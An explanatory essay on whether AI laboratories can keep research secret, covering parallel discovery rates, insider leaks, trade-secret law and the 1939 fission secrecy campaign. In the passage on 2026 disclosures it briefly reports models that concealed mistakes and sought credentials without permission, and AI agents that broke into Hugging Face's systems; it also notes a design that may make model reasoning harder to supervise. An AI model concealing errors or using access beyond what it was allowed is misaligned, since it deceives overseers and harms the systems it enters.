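# Can AI research results be kept secret? Parallel discovery and disclosure by insiders

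## What AI laboratories keep secret and how it gets out

Secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) research means withholding methods, findings or finished systems from other researchers and the public. Google, Meta and OpenAI published much of their work through the 2010s. Since then, they and newer companies such as Anthropic have treated their best methods as commercial secrets. Some people who worry about dangerous research also want laboratories to withhold certain results for everyone's sake. Two things work against secrecy: other groups reach the same result independently (independent discovery, or parallel discovery), and people with authorised access share it without permission (insider disclosure). Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and virologists faced both problems before AI researchers did.

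### The layers of a result

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. A computer adjusts these numbers during training, a long and expensive run over text and other data. Suppose a laboratory finds that its models learn faster when it presents the training documents in a certain order, which halves the cost of training. The laboratory now has several things to keep secret, and they can get out in different ways.

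| Layer | In the example | How it tends to get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence proof: the bare knowledge that something works | The order of documents can halve the cost | A boast, or a sudden price cut |
| Idea | Easy documents first, with a small model to judge difficulty | One sentence in conversation |
| Recipe | The difficulty scale, the schedule, the settings for each size of model | An internal document, or a rival's own experiments |
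| Code | The files that sort the documents and feed them in | Copying, by an employee or an intruder |
| Tacit knowledge: know-how that people carry and papers do not convey | A feel for which early signs mean that a run will fail | A change of employer |
| Model weights | The finished model | Theft of a very large file, or deliberate release |

An idea is hard to guard because a person can carry it out in memory, leaving no file for a security team to trace. A model's weights are large files, so a company can at least watch its network for a transfer of that size. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model at once, but will not necessarily learn how the laboratory made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) rates all three as "quite opaque" about their practices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett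 and Scher, 2025) therefore treats security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for building or training a model) as separate research problems.

An existence proof, the bare fact that a line of research worked, can save a rival most of the search, even though it may seem the least important layer of a secret. Suppose that ten lines of research look equally promising, each has twenty variants worth testing, a test takes a week, and exactly one of the two hundred variants works. Testing them one at a time in random order takes a team about a hundred weeks on average. A rival who hears only which line worked has twenty variants left and needs about ten weeks, even without knowing how the method works. In practice, teams test in parallel, and the saving is smaller if everyone already favoured the right line. It is larger if most people in the field had thought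 the result impossible, since the news also gives managers a reason to fund a search at all.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in a public conversation about American leadership in AI, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) dates the conversation to 11 March 2025. He gave no example, and he was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage at the time, so the round figure deserves some caution. The order of magnitude is plausible, though, because a small change that cuts the cost of a billion-dollar training run by a tenth saves $100 million the first time anyone uses it.

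Such a secret can be worth a great deal of money but give its owner very little lead time (the time between one group having a result and others being able to use it). Amodei estimated in the same conversation that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given level of model ability to roughly a quarter each year. At that rate, a method that halves costs equals about six months of the field's ordinary progress, and one that saves a tenth equals about four weeks.

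### From open papers to closed reports

For about a decade, the large technology companies recruited academics from universities partly by promising that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*). Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* described the transformer, the design OpenAI then used for its GPT models. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, accounted for 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to a count by the search company Zeta Alpha that the technology news site Sifted reported.

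The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed the commercial stakes. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores at length but omitted the model's size, architecture (its internal layout) and training method, citing competition and safety. By February 2024, Albergotti wrote, the leading companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Anthropic said that it still published all of its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. The big companies still published many papers, but these had become less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked.

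Google DeepMind did the same a year later, if its scientists' accounts are right. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), citing the same report, lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals among the new rules. The embargo applied to "strategic" work on generative AI, and one current researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Some of the withheld work would not give a rival a method. Researchers said that DeepMind had also held back results that showed Google's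 own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

An annual index gives a rough measure of the trend. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI reports that thirteen companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed both their criteria and the set of companies, so the size of the fall means little. The change at Meta is clearer. Albergotti called it the lone outlier for openness in early 2024, but its score then dropped from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data and training compute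 (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) remain opaque across the industry, and that many companies withhold basic facts about the model itself.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the public much about what their models did but kept the models' designs secret. Within one week of September, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, and OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and sought credentials they had no permission to use. Model designs are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That autumn Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for danger, access much like that of its own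 employees. It excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, because it considered them at high risk of leaking.

AI companies now also guard against leaks through outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. A longer summary, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), includes the companies' replies. Anthropic reserves a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, but says that evaluators choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. OpenAI says that it does not demand full editorial control and usually just removes confidential material. It also changed the structure, tone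 and emphasis of one report, about an episode in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The researchers who wrote that report said that their main conclusions survived.

### The routes out

When one laboratory finds a method, its rivals can often discover it independently, without a leak, because they read the same earlier papers, hire from the same universities and face the same bottlenecks.

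Insider disclosure can be very small and still give away a layer. On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, from a source familiar with the work, that OpenAI had built a technique by the name of recurrent depth into its model Astra, as Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores* (2026) recounts. In a model of this design, data passes through the same layers several times before the model produces the next word. Two words told every competitor which line of research OpenAI had thought worth putting into its flagship. The recipe, the code and the weights stayed where they were. (OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information; they deny being the source.)

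People who change jobs take their tacit knowledge with them, even if they copy no files. Google DeepMind has tried to slow this down with contracts. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* cites former employees who said that these contracts bar some British staff from working for a rival for up to a year after they leave, during which they still draw their salary. Two of them said that six months was common. During that time, what the person knows becomes outdated as the field advances.

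Outsiders know least about theft, since a competent thief leaves the victim unaware. Amodei said he was sure people were trying to steal Anthropic's algorithmic secrets and that they "may be succeeding", which is an admission that the company could not tell. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions in a single line the arrest of a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. This is only an accusation, but a spy looking for an idea may learn more by recording conversations than by breaking into the servers.

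Finally, secrets can get out through the product itself. When a company sells access to a model, customers can see the model's speed, price and answers, and each of these narrows the range of methods the company could have used. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers. This is called distillation, and it transfers ability without access to the method or the weights.

American trade-secret law treats these routes very differently. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. They do not include independent derivation or reverse engineering, which is working backwards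 from a product to the method behind it. A laboratory whose rival finds the same method unaided therefore has no claim under this law. (A patent would bind even an independent inventor, but to get one the owner has to publish the invention.)

A defendant who took a secret improperly cannot use the defense that reverse engineering could have revealed it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*. Because the law requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, an employer that lets staff talk freely about methods with outsiders weakens its own legal position. It therefore has a reason to police even conversations that do no harm in themselves.

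### Profit, national security and safety

Whether a delay is long enough depends on what the secrecy is for. A company that wants profit needs to stay ahead long enough to win customers, and a lead of a few months can be profitable. DeepMind's embargo and its common non-compete period both last six months, which suggests roughly how long Google thinks a method keeps its commercial value. Such a company can also tolerate a partial leak. If one of five competitors learns the method, the company still has an advantage over the other four.

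Governments that want a military or strategic lead need secrecy for far longer, and they face opponents with professional spies. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the United States races to build advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide. The country would have to stay ahead of other states until it could turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and meanwhile keep the technology from terrorists. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that such leads last. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that advantages disappear in months. His figures date from 2025 and come from test scores, which don't show whether Chinese engineers used stolen methods or worked them out themselves. That difference may not matter much to whether a lead lasts.

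Amodei responds to this sort of argument by saying that chips matter as well as algorithms. However cheap a given level of ability becomes, he argues, whoever has more chips can build a better model with the same methods. He therefore puts export controls on chips first on his list and protection against espionage further down. If he is right, a country could lose many of its algorithmic secrets and still keep its lead.

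Secrecy is hardest to maintain when its purpose is safety. It has to last until someone has built a defence, which may take years, and a single group can end it by publishing. Anthropic's early history is a small example. Amodei said that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to start a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By his account, the delay had real commercial costs. Its safety benefit is hard to see, beyond the culture that he says it set within the company.

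The case for secrecy also depends on whether a laboratory is guarding a model or a method. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti cites, objects to open release because users can download a model and disable its safety features. This supports guarding weights, but is a much weaker argument against publishing a method. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) likewise concerns finished models, which staff at the two companies thought too unsafe to release. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, so the models' existence and employees' alarm about them did not stay secret for long.

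Concern for safety can also be a reason to disclose. The source behind The Information's story said that recurrent depth might improve Astra's performance while making its reasoning harder to supervise. OpenAI could not warn evaluators that this means of oversight may be weakening without also giving competitors a hint about how to build a better model.

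## How often discoveries are made twice and how often insiders talk

How long a result stays secret depends on how fast other groups find it independently and how often insiders talk. Sociologists began to count independent discoveries in the 1920s, and later counts are good enough to give rough rates. Leaks are much harder to count. The best-known attempt is a formula that a physicist fitted to three scandals, and its estimate for a company depends almost entirely on which scandal is used as the model.

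### Lists, surveys and protein structures

The most famous list of double discoveries, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), has 148 entries. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who invents it.

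Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He also suspected that other researchers were on their way to many of the discoveries now credited to one person, but stopped when they read the published result. If so, one drawback of secrecy is that rival laboratories may continue a search that publication would have given them a reason to drop.

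A list of double discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and then reviews several attempts at a proper count.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another researcher had ever beaten them to a result. 63% said it had happened at least once, and 16% more than once. Those figures cover whole careers, and only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and doubles the figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5% per project.

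Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from a shared database where structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit each finished structure. Structures normally stay confidential until the paper appears, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had independently finished closely related work. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins, which is close to Hagstrom's result from another era and a wider range of sciences. Being scooped also did less harm than the biologists feared. Most scooped teams still published, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations.

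Other counts in Clancy's review vary more. One group found that 5.6% of the lasting new technical terms in evolutionary medicine first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. That probably overstates parallel discovery, since one author may have written several of the papers. The figure for American patents is far lower. Until 2013, the US patent office awarded a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, and opened a proceeding when two parties claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from a comparable period.

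Michaël Bikard found 10,927 "paper twins" in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, by looking for pairs of papers that other authors regularly cite together in the same brackets. The twins are worded similarly and often appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. His method only works for papers that have several citations and whose citing texts are freely available, so it is useful for finding twins to study but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

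Clancy calculates that an average idea dropped by its discoverer has a 54% to 67% chance of remaining unpublished twenty years later, if the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year. But the ideas that laboratories keep secret are more important than average, and important ideas are more likely to be discovered twice. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with two discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most sought-after group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea faces a 10% yearly chance of being published by someone else, its chance of remaining unpublished for twenty years falls to 12%.

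Clancy concludes that many other people would have found an important idea if its discoverer had not, but that few would have found the same details. An AI laboratory's rivals would therefore be likely to find the idea behind a valuable method but unlikely to reproduce its details, though different details may work just as well for them. He also thinks that the ideas most likely to go undiscovered are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. A method based on such an idea is the best candidate for a long-lived secret, as long as its owner does not reveal that it works.

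### A thousand apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a thought experiment to show how many double discoveries chance alone can produce. A thousand people each independently pick one of a thousand apples at random. The chance that nobody picks a particular apple is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one person picks it is also about 37%, so the chance that two or more people pick it is about 26%.

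No apple in this orchard was certain to be picked, and 368 never were. Yet 264 were picked more than once, which would make a longer list of multiple discoveries than the one Ogburn and Thomas compiled. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore weak evidence that discoveries are bound to happen.

Someone who has picked an apple and wants to keep it secret faces a 63% chance that at least one of the other 999 people picked the same one, since each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. This risk is higher than the share of apples picked more than once, because each such apple accounts for more than one picker.

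Price's model can also be used to estimate the number of pickers from the share of picked apples that have two or more takers. If that share is 2.9%, as with Hill and Stein's proteins, there are about sixty pickers for every thousand apples. Science as a whole looks like that, with many more questions than people to work on them. But pickers can see which apples look ripe. If five hundred people crowd around the fifty best, each apple draws ten people on average, and the chance that a given apple has fewer than two takers is about one in two thousand. Competing AI laboratories all want cheaper training and better reasoning, so they are probably closer to this second case than to science as a whole.

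### Software flaws

Software flaws are a good place to measure rediscovery because two people who find the same flaw have found exactly the same thing, and the software's maker often receives both reports. The rate also matters in practice, because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw for its own use and a researcher who has told only the maker are both counting on nobody else finding it.

In 2017 the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year, a figure that Lbath, Suri and colleagues still cite in *SoK* (2026). Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published an estimate of 15% to 20% in the same year. Both estimates can be right because they draw on different data. RAND used a private stock of flaws, while Herr and his colleagues used public records from programs such as web browsers and Android, where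 many people look for the same flaws and some earn rewards for finding them.

Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Lbath and colleagues point out that this practice assumes rediscovery is rare. If the rediscovery rate is 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. At a steady 20% a year, the chance is about 5%, which most people would still accept.

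AI tools have made it harder to assume that a security flaw found by one person won't be found by another. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has a private mailing list for reports of security flaws. In *Significant raise of reports* (2026), the maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day within about two years, and that most of the recent reports were correct. The maintainers were also receiving duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before.

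In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that these duplicates had made the list almost unmanageable. Flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. The project's documentation now tells researchers to treat such flaws as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers because, it says, they surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The maintainers have not published the share of flaws that are reported twice.

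Two experiments come closer to one. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), staff of the security company AISLE took 95 flaws that its own AI system had found in well-known software and asked ten cheaper models to find them again. Each model made four passes. The best model found 65 of the 95, and all but ten of the flaws were found by at least one model in at least one setting. When the models were also given a briefing about the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. AISLE sells this kind of analysis, and its researchers made the task much easier by telling the models which files to read. The experiment therefore estimates how easily a model can recognise a flaw once it looks in the right place.

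David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave their models the same head start and got a very different result. They chose six flaws that they could link to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and gave three other models three attempts at each. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the target flaw, and four of those were on the same flaw. The models usually flagged other suspicious code in the right file. The Claude model they tested succeeded in one of its 18 attempts, but the paper's identifier for it belongs to a version from May 2025, so that result is a poor guide to what Anthropic's 2026 models could do.

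The two results conflict less than they seem to, because easy flaws have many independent finders and hard ones have hardly any. All six of David and Gervais's targets were in systems code written in C. In AISLE's test, nine of the eleven flaws that every model missed were also in C, while 18 of the 21 that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP. An average rediscovery rate therefore describes neither the easy flaws nor the hard ones.

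Anthropic's records add little evidence about how often discoveries are made twice. The security company VulnCheck counted only 2 duplicates among the 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed for Mythos and its partners. But Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of them to the people who maintain the software, and duplicates are hard to spot before a finding is reported. VulnCheck also noticed several patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

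The pace of discovery can also change abruptly. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws whose code they could date, severe ones at least ten years old were found 6 to 11 times as often per month in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025. They could not establish how much of the increase was due to AI. Public records credited AI systems with 268 flaws in 2025 and 2,290 between January and October 2026. Before 2026, anyone measuring how often people found severe flaws this old would have got a rate close to zero and might have concluded that the flaws would stay hidden for decades.

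### How often insiders talk

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. His model assumes that N people know a secret, that each of them has the same small chance p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and that one exposure is enough. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate, which gives the chance L that the secret has come out after t years:

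L(t) = 1 − exp(−t · (1 − (1 − p)^N))

(A few weeks later he corrected the version for groups that grow or shrink, in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016). The formula for a group of constant size stands.)

To find p, Grimes took three conspiracies that insiders had exposed: the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. He assumed each had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved the formula for p. The last column of the table applies each of his rates to a secret that 2,000 people know.

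| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | p per person per year | Median life with 2,000 insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 | 85 years |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 | 83 years |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 1.8 years |

A company can't use this range to predict whether its method will stay secret for two years or for eighty. Most of the spread comes from how Grimes counted people. For the NSA, he used the entire staff because he wanted the lowest plausible p, though he says far fewer would have known of the programme. Snowden was a contractor, so the staff count may not have included him. If the true number was 1,000, p rises thirtyfold, to 0.00012. For the FBI, Grimes counted only the forensic staff, and p was sixty times higher than his NSA estimate.

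The formula also puts an artificial cap on the leak rate. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N can never exceed 1, so the model allows at most one expected leak per year however many people know the secret, and no conspiracy can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead of years and calculated that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. With yearly units, the same plot would take about 3.1 years. A real leak rate can't depend on the unit of time, and replacing the expression with N times p removes the problem.

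Even a well-measured p from these cases would not apply directly to an AI company. Snowden and his counterparts at the health service and the FBI exposed what they saw as wrongdoing, and few people would see a public-interest reason to risk their careers by revealing a cheaper way to train a model. But an employee can also disclose a method without meaning to blow the whistle, by answering a friend's question or using the method at the next job. A rival laboratory may also need only one sentence to learn the method, while exposing the NSA's surveillance took documents that journalists would believe.

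*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy, one whose members have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. By that standard, p depends on the secret as well as the person. A large pay offer from a competitor or a belief that the secret endangers the public raises p, while a realistic threat of dismissal or a lawsuit lowers it.

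The limited evidence from AI companies suggests higher rates than those in the table. If the seven scientists who described DeepMind's publication rules to the Financial Times were among 5,000 insiders and all talked within one year, p would be 0.0014, almost six times the FBI figure. The number of insiders and the time period are guesses, and the scientists were describing office policy, which people discuss more freely than the settings of a training run. Even so, it would be rash to plan around a rate as low as four in a million.

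### Both routes together

If discoveries and leaks each arrive at a constant rate and do not affect one another, the two rates simply add up. Suppose that k rivals each find the result at rate d, and N insiders each leak it at rate p. The chance S that the secret survives to time t is then

S(t) = exp(−(k·d + N·p) · t)

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has five rivals, each with a 20% chance per year of finding its method. That chance corresponds to a continuous rate d of −ln(0.8), or 0.223, per rival and 1.116 for all five. The median life of the secret is ln 2 divided by 1.116, which is 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months. Adding 2,000 insiders with p = 0.0001 raises the total rate by 0.2 and shortens the median to 6.3 months.

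| Rivals | Insiders | Median life | Chance of lasting a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | none who leak | 7.5 months | 33% |
| 5 | 200 | 7.3 months | 32% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 6.3 months | 27% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 months | 65% |
| 1 | none who leak | 37 months | 80% |
| none | 2,000 | 42 months | 82% |

A laboratory that stops every leak gains about five weeks if it has five rivals and seventeen months if it has only one. Tight internal security therefore helps most when a group is far ahead of everyone else or works on something few others are trying, and least in a crowded race. This conclusion depends on the invented numbers in the table and would change with a higher p. At 0.0014, the rate from the DeepMind guess, the 2,000 insiders would be a bigger danger than all five rivals together.

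The formula measures only how long the laboratory is the only one with its method. A rival who finds the method will probably keep it secret too. If each of the five rivals had to find it unaided, the median time until all of them had it would be about nine years. A company that wants an advantage over most of its competitors therefore need not worry much about the first rediscovery, but it is a real concern for someone trying to keep a dangerous method from everyone who might use it carelessly.

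The assumption that rivals search independently is also wrong, because they draw on the same public work and increasingly on the same AI models. A method is therefore likely to be about equally hard for all of them to find. Suppose that half of all secrets are easy and half are hard, and that each rival has a 38% chance per year of discovering an easy one and a 2% chance of discovering a hard one. The average chance is still 20%. If every secret faced that average chance, 3.5% would stay undiscovered by five rivals for three years. In the mixed case 37% would, and nearly all of those would be hard ones. The kernel flaws that experts missed for a decade fit this pattern.

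Rival research communities drift apart when they can't read each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Studies that Clancy reviews found that the two sides' paper titles became less alike each year of the war. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

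If AI laboratories keep withholding their methods from each other, d may fall as their research diverges, and each new secret may last longer than the one before. Engineers who change employers counteract this by taking their knowledge of those methods with them. There was less movement of this kind between Soviet and American mathematics, since few Soviet mathematicians could take a job at a university like Harvard.

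Leaks can also speed up rediscovery. The formula treats a leak as the end of the secret, but many leaks reveal only that something works, or which line of research it belongs to. Such a hint doesn't disclose the secret itself, but it raises d for everyone who hears it. In the example of two hundred variants in ten lines of research, a rival who learned the right line needed a tenth of the time. If a hint raised each rival's rate tenfold in the invented laboratory, the median time to the first rediscovery would drop from seven and a half months to about three weeks.

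Most of the data omit secrets that were kept. Grimes fitted his rate to conspiracies that failed, and he concedes that this may make p too high, though he expects his high estimates of how many people were involved to outweigh the bias. The bias can be large. If a hundred secret programmes of equal size each run for six years and insiders expose ten of them, the correct rate for a whole programme is about 0.018 exposures a year. An observer who hears only of those ten, and assumes as Grimes did that each had an even chance of exposure, gets 0.116, more than six times the correct rate.

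For independent discovery, the bias can be in the opposite direction, making it look rarer than it is. If two companies find the same trick and keep it secret, no list of double discoveries will include them, and each will overvalue its secret. RAND avoided part of this problem by starting with flaws that their owners had kept private and checking which ones outsiders later found. An AI laboratory could do the same with its own methods by recording the date of each unpublished result and the date when an outside paper first describes it.

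## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

In the spring of 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade colleagues in four countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission, because they feared that Nazi Germany would use the results to build a bomb. The plan collapsed within a week of reaching Paris. A second attempt, in 1940, kept American results out of the journals for the rest of the war. The American government then took over responsibility for secrecy, but several people at the laboratory that designed the bomb passed information to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

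Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron, one of the particles that make up a nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on the average number of neutrons released per fission, which had to be well above one because some neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing fission.

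### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, when he realised that some element might sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. Szilard first took out a British patent and persuaded the government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money and thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

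Szilard was in New York when news of fission arrived. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and thought it cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume it would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. He explained that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. He said he would cable if his colleagues in New York reached any agreement. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if the French held back.

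When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had independently found the same thing by the middle of March. Weart writes that these were the only two groups doing such an experiment, though both believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the question.

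The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi gave way to the majority and asked the journal to wait. When Fermi heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold his results once he noticed that Columbia could read them but was not publishing its own.

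On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, and so did a group in Washington that had seen neutrons of a different kind. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

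Joliot first replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press already knew about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered the next day that this work was harmless because it concerned a side effect, neutrons that appeared some seconds after fission. Joliot's decision arrived the same day: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

Joliot's colleagues later recalled several reasons for his refusal. He believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The group thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, but they hoped to develop nuclear power soon and needed credit for discoveries to raise money. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact when its only visible backers were two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. A cable from Fermi or Bohr might have impressed them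 more. Even if every laboratory complied, they expected copies of the withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly presented their March discovery as a confirmation of the Washington group's. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of 1945, mentions only one reason, a letter that the *Physical Review* had printed because its author sent it in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

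On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Columbia's earlier estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French error made the danger look closer than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Both countries soon had official research programmes.

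Weart's view that Szilard came "within an inch of success" seems generous. Fermi had agreed against his convictions, and George Pegram, the senior physicist the Columbia group had asked to decide, had not made up his mind. German chemists had discovered fission, and their colleagues could have looked for the neutrons themselves. But the pact needed to last only five months to be useful, because scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September. Only two groups were doing the experiment, so it was not absurd to hope they would keep quiet that long.

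Szilard has become a model for people who want to head off dangerous technologies. Katja Grace wrote a 72-page study of him for MIRI, an institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the study was meant to check whether he really had foreseen a threat years ahead and reduced it. His warnings in 1939 were correct, but they did almost nothing to keep fission research secret.

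### Breit's committee

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy. In April 1940, at one of the committee's rare meetings, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already started in February, when he sent the *Physical Review* a paper which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work, with a request not to print it. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof, and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who had the most to lose by not publishing.

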